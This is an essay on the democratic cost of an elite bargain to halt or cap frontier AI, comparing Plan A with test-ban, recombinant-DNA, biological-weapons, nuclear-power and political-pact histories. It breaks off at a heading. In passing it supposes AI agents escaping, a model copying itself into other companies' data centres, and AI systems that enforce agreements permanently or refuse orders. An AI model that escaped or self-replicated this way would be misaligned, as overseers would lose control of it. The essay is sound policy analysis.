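In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Opposition to testing spread over the next few years. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1959 radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth so that scientists could measure the strontium-90 in them. People could understand the danger of fallout to their families without knowing anything about missiles.

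The governments first tried a pause in nuclear testing. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. The moratorium took another seven months to settle, and the countries rushed through many more tests in the meantime. AI developers who knew that a pause on training was coming would have the same reason to rush.

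The moratorium then held for nearly three years, under two American presidents, without a treaty or any inspectors. France never joined and tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet tests soon included a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. Tests on that scale take a long time to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their government was still observing the moratorium.

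### Three governments and the Senate

Verification was the main obstacle to a permanent ban on nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect thousands of kilometres away, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for about seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

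Eighteen countries were discussing disarmament in Geneva: five from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the test ban treaty by themselves. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened their leaders, and in July 1963 their negotiators met in Moscow and finished in 12 days. They still couldn't agree on inspections, so they banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. President Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty prohibited essentially "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

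The Senate held public hearings and approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19 (The Daily Item, *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone*, 2013). That was 14 votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Kennedy had assured the senators that the text was the whole agreement. But America's military chiefs had given their support in return for a promise to keep up a vigorous programme of underground testing.

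This was an elite bargain that elected representatives could read and refuse, which is more than anyone could do with the White House accord. But the approval was one-sided, since Soviet citizens had no comparable vote. The treaty is still in force more than sixty years later.

Historians disagree about how much public pressure mattered. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* argues that concern about fallout finally forced the governments to negotiate. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about world opinion, but also about their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. Public pressure probably made some agreement necessary, but the governments chose which one to sign based on their own interests.

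### What happened to the tests underground

The treaty worked well as a public health measure, although France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere. It did much less to slow the arms race. The National Security Archive says the treaty made underground tests routine, and the two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

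Once the fallout had mostly gone, many people no longer had a reason to protest. Fallout from underground tests was not going to turn up in children's teeth, so those who wanted to end the arms race had lost their most persuasive argument. The United States signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996 but hasn't ratified it.

The governments also withheld information from their own publics. Underground tests sometimes leaked, or "vented", radioactive material, and the treaty forbade any explosion whose debris crossed a border. A State Department document released by the National Security Archive describes a "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" between the superpowers. Each could complain to the other in private, but neither wanted to give people a new reason to oppose testing. The two governments that monitored the treaty therefore shared an interest in hiding possible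 breaches of it.

Something similar could happen with AI, since a ban on releasing powerful models would hide their development from the public without stopping it. If AI agents occasionally escaped, two governments with a confidential channel for reporting incidents might prefer to deal with the escapes without telling the public. A rule requiring them to publish reports of incidents after a short delay would make that harder.

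### Asilomar

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying a cancer gene, for example, might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop the most worrying experiments with this "recombinant" DNA. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume the work under safeguards that depended on the risk of each experiment.

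Amodei's proposal for AI resembles the one biologists made at Asilomar in some ways, because in both cases the people closest to the technology asked for restraint before anyone forced them to. The biologists also chose which questions to discuss, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and almost nobody from outside science had a say. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that commentators on gene editing keep recommending Asilomar as a model, although scholars who study science have long criticised it as insular.

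The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. It could regulate only those it funded, so a private company could ignore the rules. But for academics, the threat of losing NIH funding was serious. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) records that an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on humans in Italy and Israel in 1980. He had misled regulators, and he lost his access to NIH money.

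### The citizens of Cambridge

Harvard was meanwhile planning a laboratory for fairly risky recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a local newspaper wrote about the plan, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings in the summer of 1976, and more people came than could fit in. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the research, including Ruth Hubbard, who said she was "frankly terrified" by it. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by radical scientists who took part in the dispute.

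The council also appointed a board of residents to study the question. Cambridge Day says the board included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. The council extended the moratorium while the board worked.

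In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council then rejected Vellucci's proposal to ban the research completely. It adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations with no votes against, and Vellucci voted for them.

The scientists' moratorium and the city's each lasted about seven months and ended with similar rules. The residents mostly copied guidelines that experts had written, and their main contribution was to give the rules authority. The NIH's rules were conditions of its grants, whereas the city's were law, applied to everyone working in Cambridge, and could be changed by councillors whom residents could vote out. The council split 5–4 in July but was unanimous in February, which suggests that the hearings persuaded people or at least satisfied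 them.

The residents also depended on the scientists, because without Asilomar and the NIH they would have had no draft rules to improve and would probably have needed far longer than seven months. Expert agreement and public control worked well together here. The experts acted first, and the public kept the power to refuse.

Gizmodo reports that Cambridge lost Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, who moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy. A city can regulate only what happens inside it, and an AI company could move its training to another data centre more easily than Maniatis could move his laboratory. The question in Cambridge was also easier than the one about AI, because little money depended on the answer yet, the experiments were small enough to contain, and the feared bacteria never appeared. If the danger had turned out to be real,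 the board might have had to recommend a permanent ban, and a unanimous vote would have been much less likely.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The public played little part in this, although some Americans had been protesting against chemical and biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear bombs, so the United States gave up little.

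The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the beginning. In the 1970s it built a huge secret programme, much of it disguised as civilian research. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and the Russian government admitted to it in 1992.

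The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, and no country openly has biological weapons. The treaty may well have discouraged many governments from developing them. But the Soviet Union violated it for most of twenty years with few consequences. That would be far too long for a violation of an agreement on superintelligence to continue.

In the 1990s, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. The problem is worse for AI, because the same chips can serve customers or train a banned model, and the companies that own them are worth far more.

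A free press in the Soviet Union might have exposed the country's biological weapons programme within weeks of the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. Inspectors can't be everywhere, and journalists, courts and legislatures in each country can do some of their work. When one party to an agreement is a dictatorship, inspectors don't have that help there.

### Nuclear power and the fear of tyranny

Jeffery Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that governments have often stifled one industry while the rest of society carried on as usual. He is responding to people who accept that AI is dangerous but oppose stopping it because they think only a worldwide police state could enforce a long ban. Companies could move to countries with looser rules, and better algorithms might one day let people train dangerous models on personal computers.

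Heninger's main example is nuclear power. In 1973 the American government expected it to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were too expensive to build, and hardly any opened for decades. Heninger accepts that this probably slowed economic growth, but restricting nuclear power didn't require a dictatorship, or even a law against it.

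Nuclear power in the United States was limited by a series of separate decisions and events, not by a bargain. Congress created a commission to regulate it, protesters occupied building sites, local groups went to court, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened people who had never thought about reactors. Nuclear plants are also fairly easy to inspect because they are enormous and can't move. Each decision that limited nuclear power was open to challenge, but voters never got to choose the final result, just as they wouldn't have under an elite bargain.

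Economic conditions, as well as regulation and protest, slowed American reactor construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and companies began cancelling plants several years before Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how many they would have built under looser rules. France built most of its reactors in the same period, so the American slowdown didn't stop construction elsewhere. Heninger points out that even new plants abroad use designs from before 1970, which suggests that American regulation held back research everywhere. That would support the hope of slowing AI worldwide by restricting it in one country, but reactor research might have slowed anyway once the market shrank.

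He argues that research doesn't simply move abroad because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and a tolerant legal system come together. If regulators crush such a cluster, another country can't easily rebuild it. Copying something that already exists is much easier, so he thinks governments have a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread. He also lists research on cooling the planet artificially, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, as useful work that ordinary institutions have held back.

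Heninger acknowledges that AI is harder to stop because researchers can work remotely, a finished model is easy to copy, and whoever adopts powerful AI might gain a great deal. But he argues that frontier AI depends on a handful of suppliers and on expensive chips that governments can track. He also expects progress in algorithms to slow once money and talent go elsewhere.

His argument is convincing against the claim that any long halt must lead to tyranny, but weaker as a prediction that a halt would hold. A secret superintelligence might give its owner an advantage over the rest of the world, which a secret reactor doesn't, so governments would have to catch nearly everyone who broke the ban. His examples also cover only about 50 years. He concedes that there is much less evidence about a pause of 1,000 years, which he thinks would depend on convincing each new generation that the rules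 were worth keeping.

### The technologies nobody built

Six famous cases can't show how often restraint works, because people remember some outcomes better than others. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected a much longer list of delayed or abandoned technologies. Governments considered or started more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Engineers abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet.

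Maas argues that restraint is more common than it seems because cases of it are easy to miss. People hear much less about weapons that were never built than about those that were. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

A list of abandoned technologies can also overstate how often restraint works. Maas acknowledges that many projects ended because of cost, technical trouble or quarrels between officials. As an invented example, suppose engineers proposed 100 dangerous technologies. They built 50, dropped 30 because they were too expensive or didn't work, and dropped 20 useful ones because of the danger. Restraint then succeeded with 20 of the 70 useful technologies, or 29%. Someone who remembers 45 of the technologies that were built but only 4 of the 20 dropped because of the danger would put the figure at 4 out of 49, or 8%. Someone who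 counts every abandoned project as restraint would put it at 50%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so nobody can calculate the odds of restraining AI from the historical record.

He is cautious about AI himself. Restraint has been easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI already makes money at every stage, and several companies and countries are developing it. Public dislike may be growing, which would bring AI somewhat closer to his cases of successful restraint.

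### How close are these cases to AI?

| Case | Could outsiders see the activity? | Commercial value at the time | Who had to agree | Did the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Partly, through village registers | Modest | One government and its lords | Yes |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Only with inspectors | Hoped for, but unproven | Above all, the United States and the Soviet Union | Yes, in one country |
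| Nuclear tests above ground | Yes, from other continents | Almost none | Three governments, with France and China outside | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Only by visiting laboratories | Little so far | A small field of researchers, then one city | Yes, but it was very new |
| Biological weapons | Hardly at all | None for the weapons, but a lot for related research | Many governments | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Large | Each country separately | Yes |
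| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing | Very large | At least two governments and a handful of companies | Current models do; superintelligence doesn't |

None of the six cases resembles AI in every column. The test ban is the closest match for a deal between a few rival governments, but it covered an activity that was easy to detect and had no market. Nuclear power is the closest match commercially, but countries could restrict it without worrying much about what others did. In all six cases the technology already existed, so none is direct evidence about preventing something like superintelligence. If Heninger is right that inventions are easier to prevent than to contain, these cases may make restraint look harder than it would be for superintelligence.

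The cases show that some kinds of restraint are possible. Rival governments can keep to a narrow limit for decades if each can verify the other's compliance from its own territory. Residents who have never done biological research can reach a sensible decision about its risks in about six months, at least when experts have done preparatory work. A democracy can hold back a profitable industry for a generation and remain democratic.

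None of the six cases shows rivals jointly giving up something that both considered decisive. The test ban let them keep improving their bombs, and the United States abandoned biological weapons because it had better weapons of other kinds. The Baruch Plan would have required such a sacrifice, and it failed. A ban on superintelligence would also require one, unless both governments came to see the technology as a danger to themselves, as the assurance game assumes.

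The cases also do not show whether a small group has to make the deal. Three governments finished in 12 days what 18 had been discussing for more than a year. Their small number may have helped, but they also left out of the deal the underground tests that everyone had been arguing about. The larger conference might have agreed quickly too if it had done the same.

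## What would a bargain cost in democratic accountability?

A bargain over AI could easily give the public less say than the test ban did, which the Senate voted on. How much less depends on who signs it, what they publish, what voters can do to them afterwards, and whether a later government can withdraw.

### Authorisation

Company heads have no authority over the public. If the chief executives of rival developers agreed on how fast AI should advance, each could claim permission only from a board of directors.

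An elected president has a better claim, but winning an election doesn't authorise every deal. In 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order because it got in the way of innovation. If Trump agreed with Xi to halt frontier development, he would be doing nearly the opposite of what his party had promised voters. Congress could vote to authorise the deal, but he might not ask it to.

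People in other countries would have even less say. *Introducing Plan A* proposes that states other than the United States and China eventually join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote out either of the two main decision-makers.

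Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote that under Plan A "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible". *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* first listed this among his false representations but later dropped it from the list as too ambiguous, though the co-authors still considered it misleading. One of them pointed out that the plan uses markets where it can, for example by letting companies trade permits under a cap. He also granted that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to do it badly.

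### Visibility

Some secrecy would be justified. If testers discovered that a model could design a dangerous virus, publishing the details would help anyone who wanted to make one. But the same secrecy would stop outsiders from checking whether the danger was real. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq partly with secret intelligence about its weapons that turned out to be wrong. Voters who have to take an AI emergency on trust would be in much the same position, and some of the people asking them to do so would gain power from the response.

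Plan A does better than most proposals here because developers have to publish their research. But the public would see nearly all the code and only some of the training data. Most of the data would be kept in a closed database that only AI systems could fully audit, according to an author's comment under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*. People would have to trust those AIs. The openness about research also doesn't extend to the bargaining. In the plan's 2031 dispute, voters would learn what the American president and Xi had decided, but not necessarily what either gave up for it.

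### Sanction

Voters can't remove a chief executive, and shareholders sometimes can't either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta through a special class of shares. Customers can normally punish a company by switching to a competitor, but not if every competitor has joined the deal.

Elections would also be a weak way to hold the signatories accountable. The US constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters who disliked a bargain he made could punish only his party. Signatories could also blame one another. And if both major parties supported the deal, people who opposed it would have few candidates to vote for.

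### Reversal

A bargain gives those who benefit from it a reason to defend it. Suppose an agreement lets five companies train frontier models and forbids everyone else from doing so. After ten years, those five would employ nearly everyone who knew how, own most of the suitable chips, and have plenty of money for lobbying. A legislature could repeal the rule quickly, but a sixth company might need a decade to catch up.

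Leaving Plan A would be harder still, because either country could respond by destroying the other's compute. The more an economy depended on AI, the more its voters would lose by electing a government that wanted to leave. The restriction also has no fixed end, and somebody would have to decide whether researchers had learned to align AI. Rodriguez and Cox report in their interview with Kokotajlo that the pause may continue indefinitely if researchers haven't.

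The end of Plan A is even more drastic. *Introducing Plan A* says that once everyone is very certain that AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments hand them what it calls the sovereignty layer, including control of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders keep day-to-day policy, but the AI can refuse if someone attempts a coup. The handover deliberately fails the test of reversal. It protects people only if it is irrevocable, since a president who could take the weapons back could do so just before a coup.

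Rose Hadshar, who studies AI and power at the research organisation Forethought, raised a related worry in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi: AI systems might one day enforce agreements forever, so a few powerful states could divide up the world's resources in a deal that nobody could reopen. She said it wasn't clear this would be technically possible. Past pacts had no such enforcement, and the signatories eventually died or lost power.

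### Venezuela after 1958

The Punto Fijo pact shows how a deal among a few leaders can protect a democracy at first and damage it later. A general strike and a military revolt ended the dictatorship of Marcos Pérez Jiménez in January 1958. That October, the leaders of three parties met at a house in Caracas called Puntofijo. They promised to respect the result of the coming election, defend the new government against a coup, and share cabinet posts whoever won. Just before the vote, the candidates also signed a common programme. The three parties left out the Communists, who had helped overthrow the dictator.

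Terry Karl, a political scientist, explained in *Petroleum and Political Pacts* (1987) how oil money made this possible. Business owners got protection for their property, unions got recognition and better wages, and the army got new equipment and an amnesty. There was enough oil revenue that no powerful group had to lose. Venezuela's democracy survived several attempted coups, and in 1969 a president peacefully handed power to a rival party, at a time when soldiers were taking over many neighbouring countries.

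The exclusion contributed to an armed revolt in the early 1960s by the Communists and a radical group that had split from the largest party, though the Cuban revolution also encouraged them. Karl argued that the pact had also given Venezuelan politics a lasting conservative bias, because it protected the interests of those who signed and made later reform harder. The formal coalition broke up within a decade, but the two main parties kept dividing jobs and influence between them for a generation.

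Support for that system collapsed after Karl wrote her article. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and living standards fell with them. In February 1989 a rise in bus fares set off riots, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Turnout in presidential elections fell from over 80% in 1988 to about 60% in 1993. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 after promising to end the order that began at Puntofijo. He and his successor then dismantled much of Venezuela's democracy.

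### Spain after 1977

Spain's Moncloa Pacts came four months after the country's first free election in 41 years. With prices rising by about 25% a year, Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez invited the leaders of the parties in the new parliament to his official residence. The Communists, whom his government had legalised that spring, took part. The left accepted wage increases based on expected inflation, which was lower than past inflation. In return, the government promised tax reform, more social spending and wider civil liberties. It published the agreements, and both houses of parliament endorsed them.

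Parliament then wrote a constitution, and in December 1978 about 88% of those voting approved it in a referendum. The referendum didn't directly authorise the Moncloa Pacts, but it gave Spaniards a chance to reject the political order that the bargaining had helped to create.

Spain also left out Basque nationalists. None belonged to the group of seven that drafted the constitution, their main party asked its supporters to abstain in the referendum on it, and fewer than half of Basque voters took part. An amnesty law, passed in the same month as the pacts, freed Franco's opponents from prison but also protected his officials from prosecution. The law is still in force, so the officials' privilege has outlasted the emergency.

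Several differences plausibly mattered. Spain's party leaders had just won seats in an election, whereas Venezuela's made their deal before one. Spain included the Communists, and its economic agreement was short and covered a limited set of problems. Venezuela's 1961 constitution, unlike Spain's, never went to a referendum. More people could therefore feel that the Spanish settlement was theirs.

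Two cases prove very little, though. Spain joined the European Community in 1986 and grew richer, while Venezuela depended on oil and suffered when the price fell. If oil prices had stayed high, the Punto Fijo system might still be standing, and Spain's might have fallen in a long enough depression. The Venezuelan system also lasted forty years, so it did not fail quickly. Both pacts dealt with who would govern and how to share the costs of a crisis, and neither restricted a technology.

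### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the United States had already given up democratic control over nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he wrote that a few people decided nuclear strategy, and that the public could hardly regain control because it had never had any. He called this guardianship, meaning rule by a minority that claims superior knowledge.

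The argument for guardianship goes back to Plato: governing well takes skill, most people lack it, and so those who have it should govern. Dahl took this argument seriously and divided the skill into parts. Guardians would need technical knowledge of how to achieve their aims, moral understanding of which aims to pursue, and enough virtue to pursue them even when doing so didn't suit them.

Nuclear experts had some technical knowledge, but even that was partly guesswork because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. They could estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but they had no special knowledge of moral questions, such as whether to threaten a city to protect an ally. Dahl also saw no reliable way to choose virtuous people or to make sure they stayed virtuous once they had power.

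To apply this to AI, suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, but would also postpone medical discoveries that would save 3 million lives a year. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives on average and lose 30 million. If it cut the risk by only a quarter of a point, it would save 20 million, fewer than it would lose. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than that. Even if they agreed, they would still have to make value judgments that an engineer at OpenAI is no better placed to make than a nurse: whether a sick person's death counts the same as a small chance of everybody's, and how much to value people who haven't been born.

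Dahl thought citizens could delegate a decision to experts, as a patient does with a surgeon, as long as they could take it back. He opposed giving up control permanently.

Some critics see support for guardianship in the present debate. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Alexander McCoy, who complains of an "anti-politics" in AI circles, a lack of faith in democracy and in ordinary people's ability to understand their own interests. The Cambridge residents who judged recombinant DNA research in 1976 are some evidence for his view, although they needed months to reach a judgment.

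### When there isn't time for a vote

The decision might not be able to wait months. Suppose evaluators find on a Friday evening that a new model has been copying itself into other companies' data centres, and that stopping all frontier training over the weekend would probably contain it. Two heads of government and half a dozen executives could arrange that by telephone. No legislature could debate it by Monday, and explaining the reason in public might show someone else how to cause a similar incident.

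Democracies already accept something like guardianship in such cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch without asking Congress, and health officials can quarantine a ship. If the public decides too slowly, it might not survive to correct its mistake. A defender of guardianship could add that the danger also falls on foreigners and future generations, who have no vote in the country making the decision but whom a conscientious guardian could at least consider.

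This is a good argument for letting a few people act quickly, but a much weaker one for letting them stay in charge. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies but normally limited them to six months, and the arrangement worked for centuries, until Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The halt that MIRI proposes could last for decades. If Plan A began in 2029 and ran to 2040, Americans would elect at least five new Congresses in the meantime, so there would be time to consult voters.

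It also matters who decides that an emergency is over. The people with emergency powers usually know the most about the danger, but they lose those powers if they announce that it has passed. Dahl's distinction helps here, because a legislature could authorise a short emergency halt in advance and still decide for itself whether to extend it.

### Who could read the conversations?

Checking that nobody is secretly training a banned model requires monitoring AI chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical review on LessWrong, objects that under Plan A this monitoring would make it technically trivial for governments to read what people say to AI systems, because inspectors would tap the optical cables in data centres and could see the traffic unencrypted. The critic expects people to use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns by the 2030s. An opposition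 candidate would then be planning her campaign on machines that the government could monitor.

The plan allows zero data retention, meaning the operator doesn't store what users type or what the model answers, but it limits how many chips may run this way. The critic gives three worldwide caps, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last two columns follow from those caps.

| Privacy of the conversations | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total if every cap is reached | Chips per person, with 8 billion people |
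|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 1 for every 80,000 people |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 1 for every 80 people |
| No zero retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | About 12 each |

The plan looks worse in shares than in absolute numbers. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so the middle tier alone would be several times larger than today's total, and one chip can serve many people. But the fully private tier is tiny, and the critic says it would be limited to comparatively weak models. Plan A also bans the training of new open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, so anyone who wanted a strong and private AI system would have no alternative.

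Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would probably be worse if the United States raced ahead or tried to sabotage China, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. He thought only a complete shutdown could plausibly be less frightening. He also offered to change the plan, saying it would still work acceptably with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. When another reader said terrorists would engineer pandemics if the ban were dropped, one of the plan's authors agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought better defences might prevent the worst.

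In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander instead replies by comparing chip rules to those on Xanax, an addictive medicine whose factories must register with the government and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors but haven't produced a police state. He adds that companies already monitor conversations. Before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report his ChatGPT account to the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Monitoring has since become stricter in some respects. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, although it expects customers to dislike this, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

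Alexander is right that registering chip factories is ordinary regulation, but the comparison with Xanax doesn't cover the cable taps, because pharmacy inspections don't involve listening to patients. Company monitoring is also different from government access. A participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that American officials can already demand recorded conversations, but they must give the company a good reason. They could lie about the reason, but with a tap in the building they wouldn't need to give one.

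The critic's more serious point is that nothing would force governments to keep their promise about privacy. The United States would respond if China secretly trained a banned model, because that would put it in danger. But the United States would lose nothing if China read its own citizens' conversations, and may be doing the same to Americans. So the threats that enforce the rest of the bargain wouldn't protect citizens' privacy.

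### The same plan without the safeguards

Another participant in the discussion turned this into a general objection. For any Plan X that deals with the danger from AI and also spreads power widely, there will be a Plan X* that is identical except that those carrying it out keep the power for themselves. They choose between the two, and they would prefer X*. The participant asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could have Plan A without the privacy.

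Taken literally, this objection applies to every constitution, since any of them could turn into one in which the ruler ignores the courts. Yet many rulers obey the courts, partly because they need other people. A president who wants to rule by force needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes, and enough of them may refuse. Hadshar worries that AI could remove this limit by letting a small group do enormous amounts of work with little human cooperation. If she is right, the objection is stronger for AI than for anything before it.

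In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, praising Plan A for being fairly robust to partial or worse implementation. This is a virtue if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but it also means that a government could drop the safeguards for the public and still get most of the safety. In the exchanges about Krier's critique, one of the plan's authors says that total research transparency isn't essential. In the comments on *AI 2040: Plan A*, an author was open to restricting what researchers may tell one another, if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. Kokotajlo had already called the privacy caps adjustable and offered to loosen them, but a government could tighten them just as easily.

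Alexander concedes much of this. He writes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models, which concentrates power, and leave out the requirement to publish research, which spreads it. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement suggests a more drastic variant in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks this would be popular and that the government already has the legal powers. Plan A can't rule out such changes because, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

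He replies that power can be more or less concentrated, so a consortium is still better than one dictator. He adds that research transparency would make it harder for a leader to use AI to seize power at home. He thinks AI concentrates power by its nature and that Plan A resists this about as well as any available plan, except perhaps a full shutdown. He says governments could turn any rival plan authoritarian too.

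This answers the claim that Plan A is uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't give the consortium a reason to stay with Plan A once it has the chips. The participant who raised the objection prefers a shutdown for that reason, but a shutdown could go wrong in a similar way if governments closed every private laboratory and kept a secret one. A secret laboratory might be somewhat harder to hide under a shutdown, because inspectors wouldn't have to tell its work apart from permitted training.

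The participant allows for one way out, in which voters who understand what is happening refuse to support any leader who drops the safeguards. The participant is very pessimistic about this, given how American elections work.

### Compared with a race

Supporters of a bargain reply that the alternative isn't democratic either, since nobody voted for OpenAI to train GPT-6 Astra. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would have to be fast and secret, and therefore without public input. If an AI system can defeat the Chinese army, the few people who control it can also defeat the rest of the United States, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI would refuse only if someone had built it to, and developers in a race might not take the time. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory probably wouldn't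 preserve the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

Their argument depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage. They assume this for the sake of argument because advocates of racing do. If AI improves gradually and several companies stay close in capability, a race is less dangerous to democracy. Competition might even protect democracy, since no single company could dictate terms.

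Alexander thinks that without intervention, one company will probably come to dominate and then merge its interests with those of the most ambitious people in government. Plan A predicts that its proposals would instead result in about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leader's compute in 2035. That would be a real gain for accountability, but it depends on the sharing of research and chips, which the altered version of the plan would leave out.

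Hadshar sees an unavoidable trade-off in government oversight of AI companies. Oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse their power, because company heads who can't act without the president's approval are less able to refuse him.

People who want a complete ban on frontier AI development think it would add very little to governments' existing powers. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that states have long banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They argue that the ban would also bind governments, so they couldn't take over the work themselves, and that inspectors could leave ordinary people alone because frontier AI still needs huge numbers of specialized chips.

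That is convincing for the near future. But according to the same page, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop within perhaps ten years unless governments also restrict better chips and research on algorithms. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover scientists' work as well as data centres, which is still far from totalitarianism but goes well beyond inspecting large buildings.

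### How much of the cost is left?

A bargain sacrifices less accountability when the alternative is a race. If six executives have no mandate to slow AI down, they also have none to speed it up. A bargain may therefore be no less authorised than what exists now, and it would be better authorised if Congress approved it. Plan A could also let the public see more than it can today. A restriction is also easier to reverse than the creation of a superintelligence, provided that the parties haven't given someone a permanent privilege to enforce it.

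Other harms come from the bargain itself. When companies compete, a customer who distrusts one can use another, and an employee who is worried about her employer's plans can work for a rival. A deal among all of them weakens both options. Government taps in every large data centre would also be new, as would a consortium whose members can lose much of their economies by leaving. These harms are no smaller if a race would be worse. They may be worth accepting, but only if the danger is large and fairly close. People who think superintelligence is many decades away should see them as almost pure loss, and thezvi, who takes Plan A seriously, says that such people should oppose the plan.

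The comparison also covers only an elite bargain and an unrestricted race. At most, it shows that the bargain is better, and a restriction that a legislature debated and passed might be better than either.

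## Would democratic politics restrict AI without a bargain?

A legislature can cap or ban a technology without any deal among executives or presidents, if enough voters want it and their representatives act. By late 2026 most American voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Lawmakers had passed several AI laws, but almost none limited what a company may develop. The firmest restrictions came from small towns that didn't want data centres nearby.

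### What do voters want?

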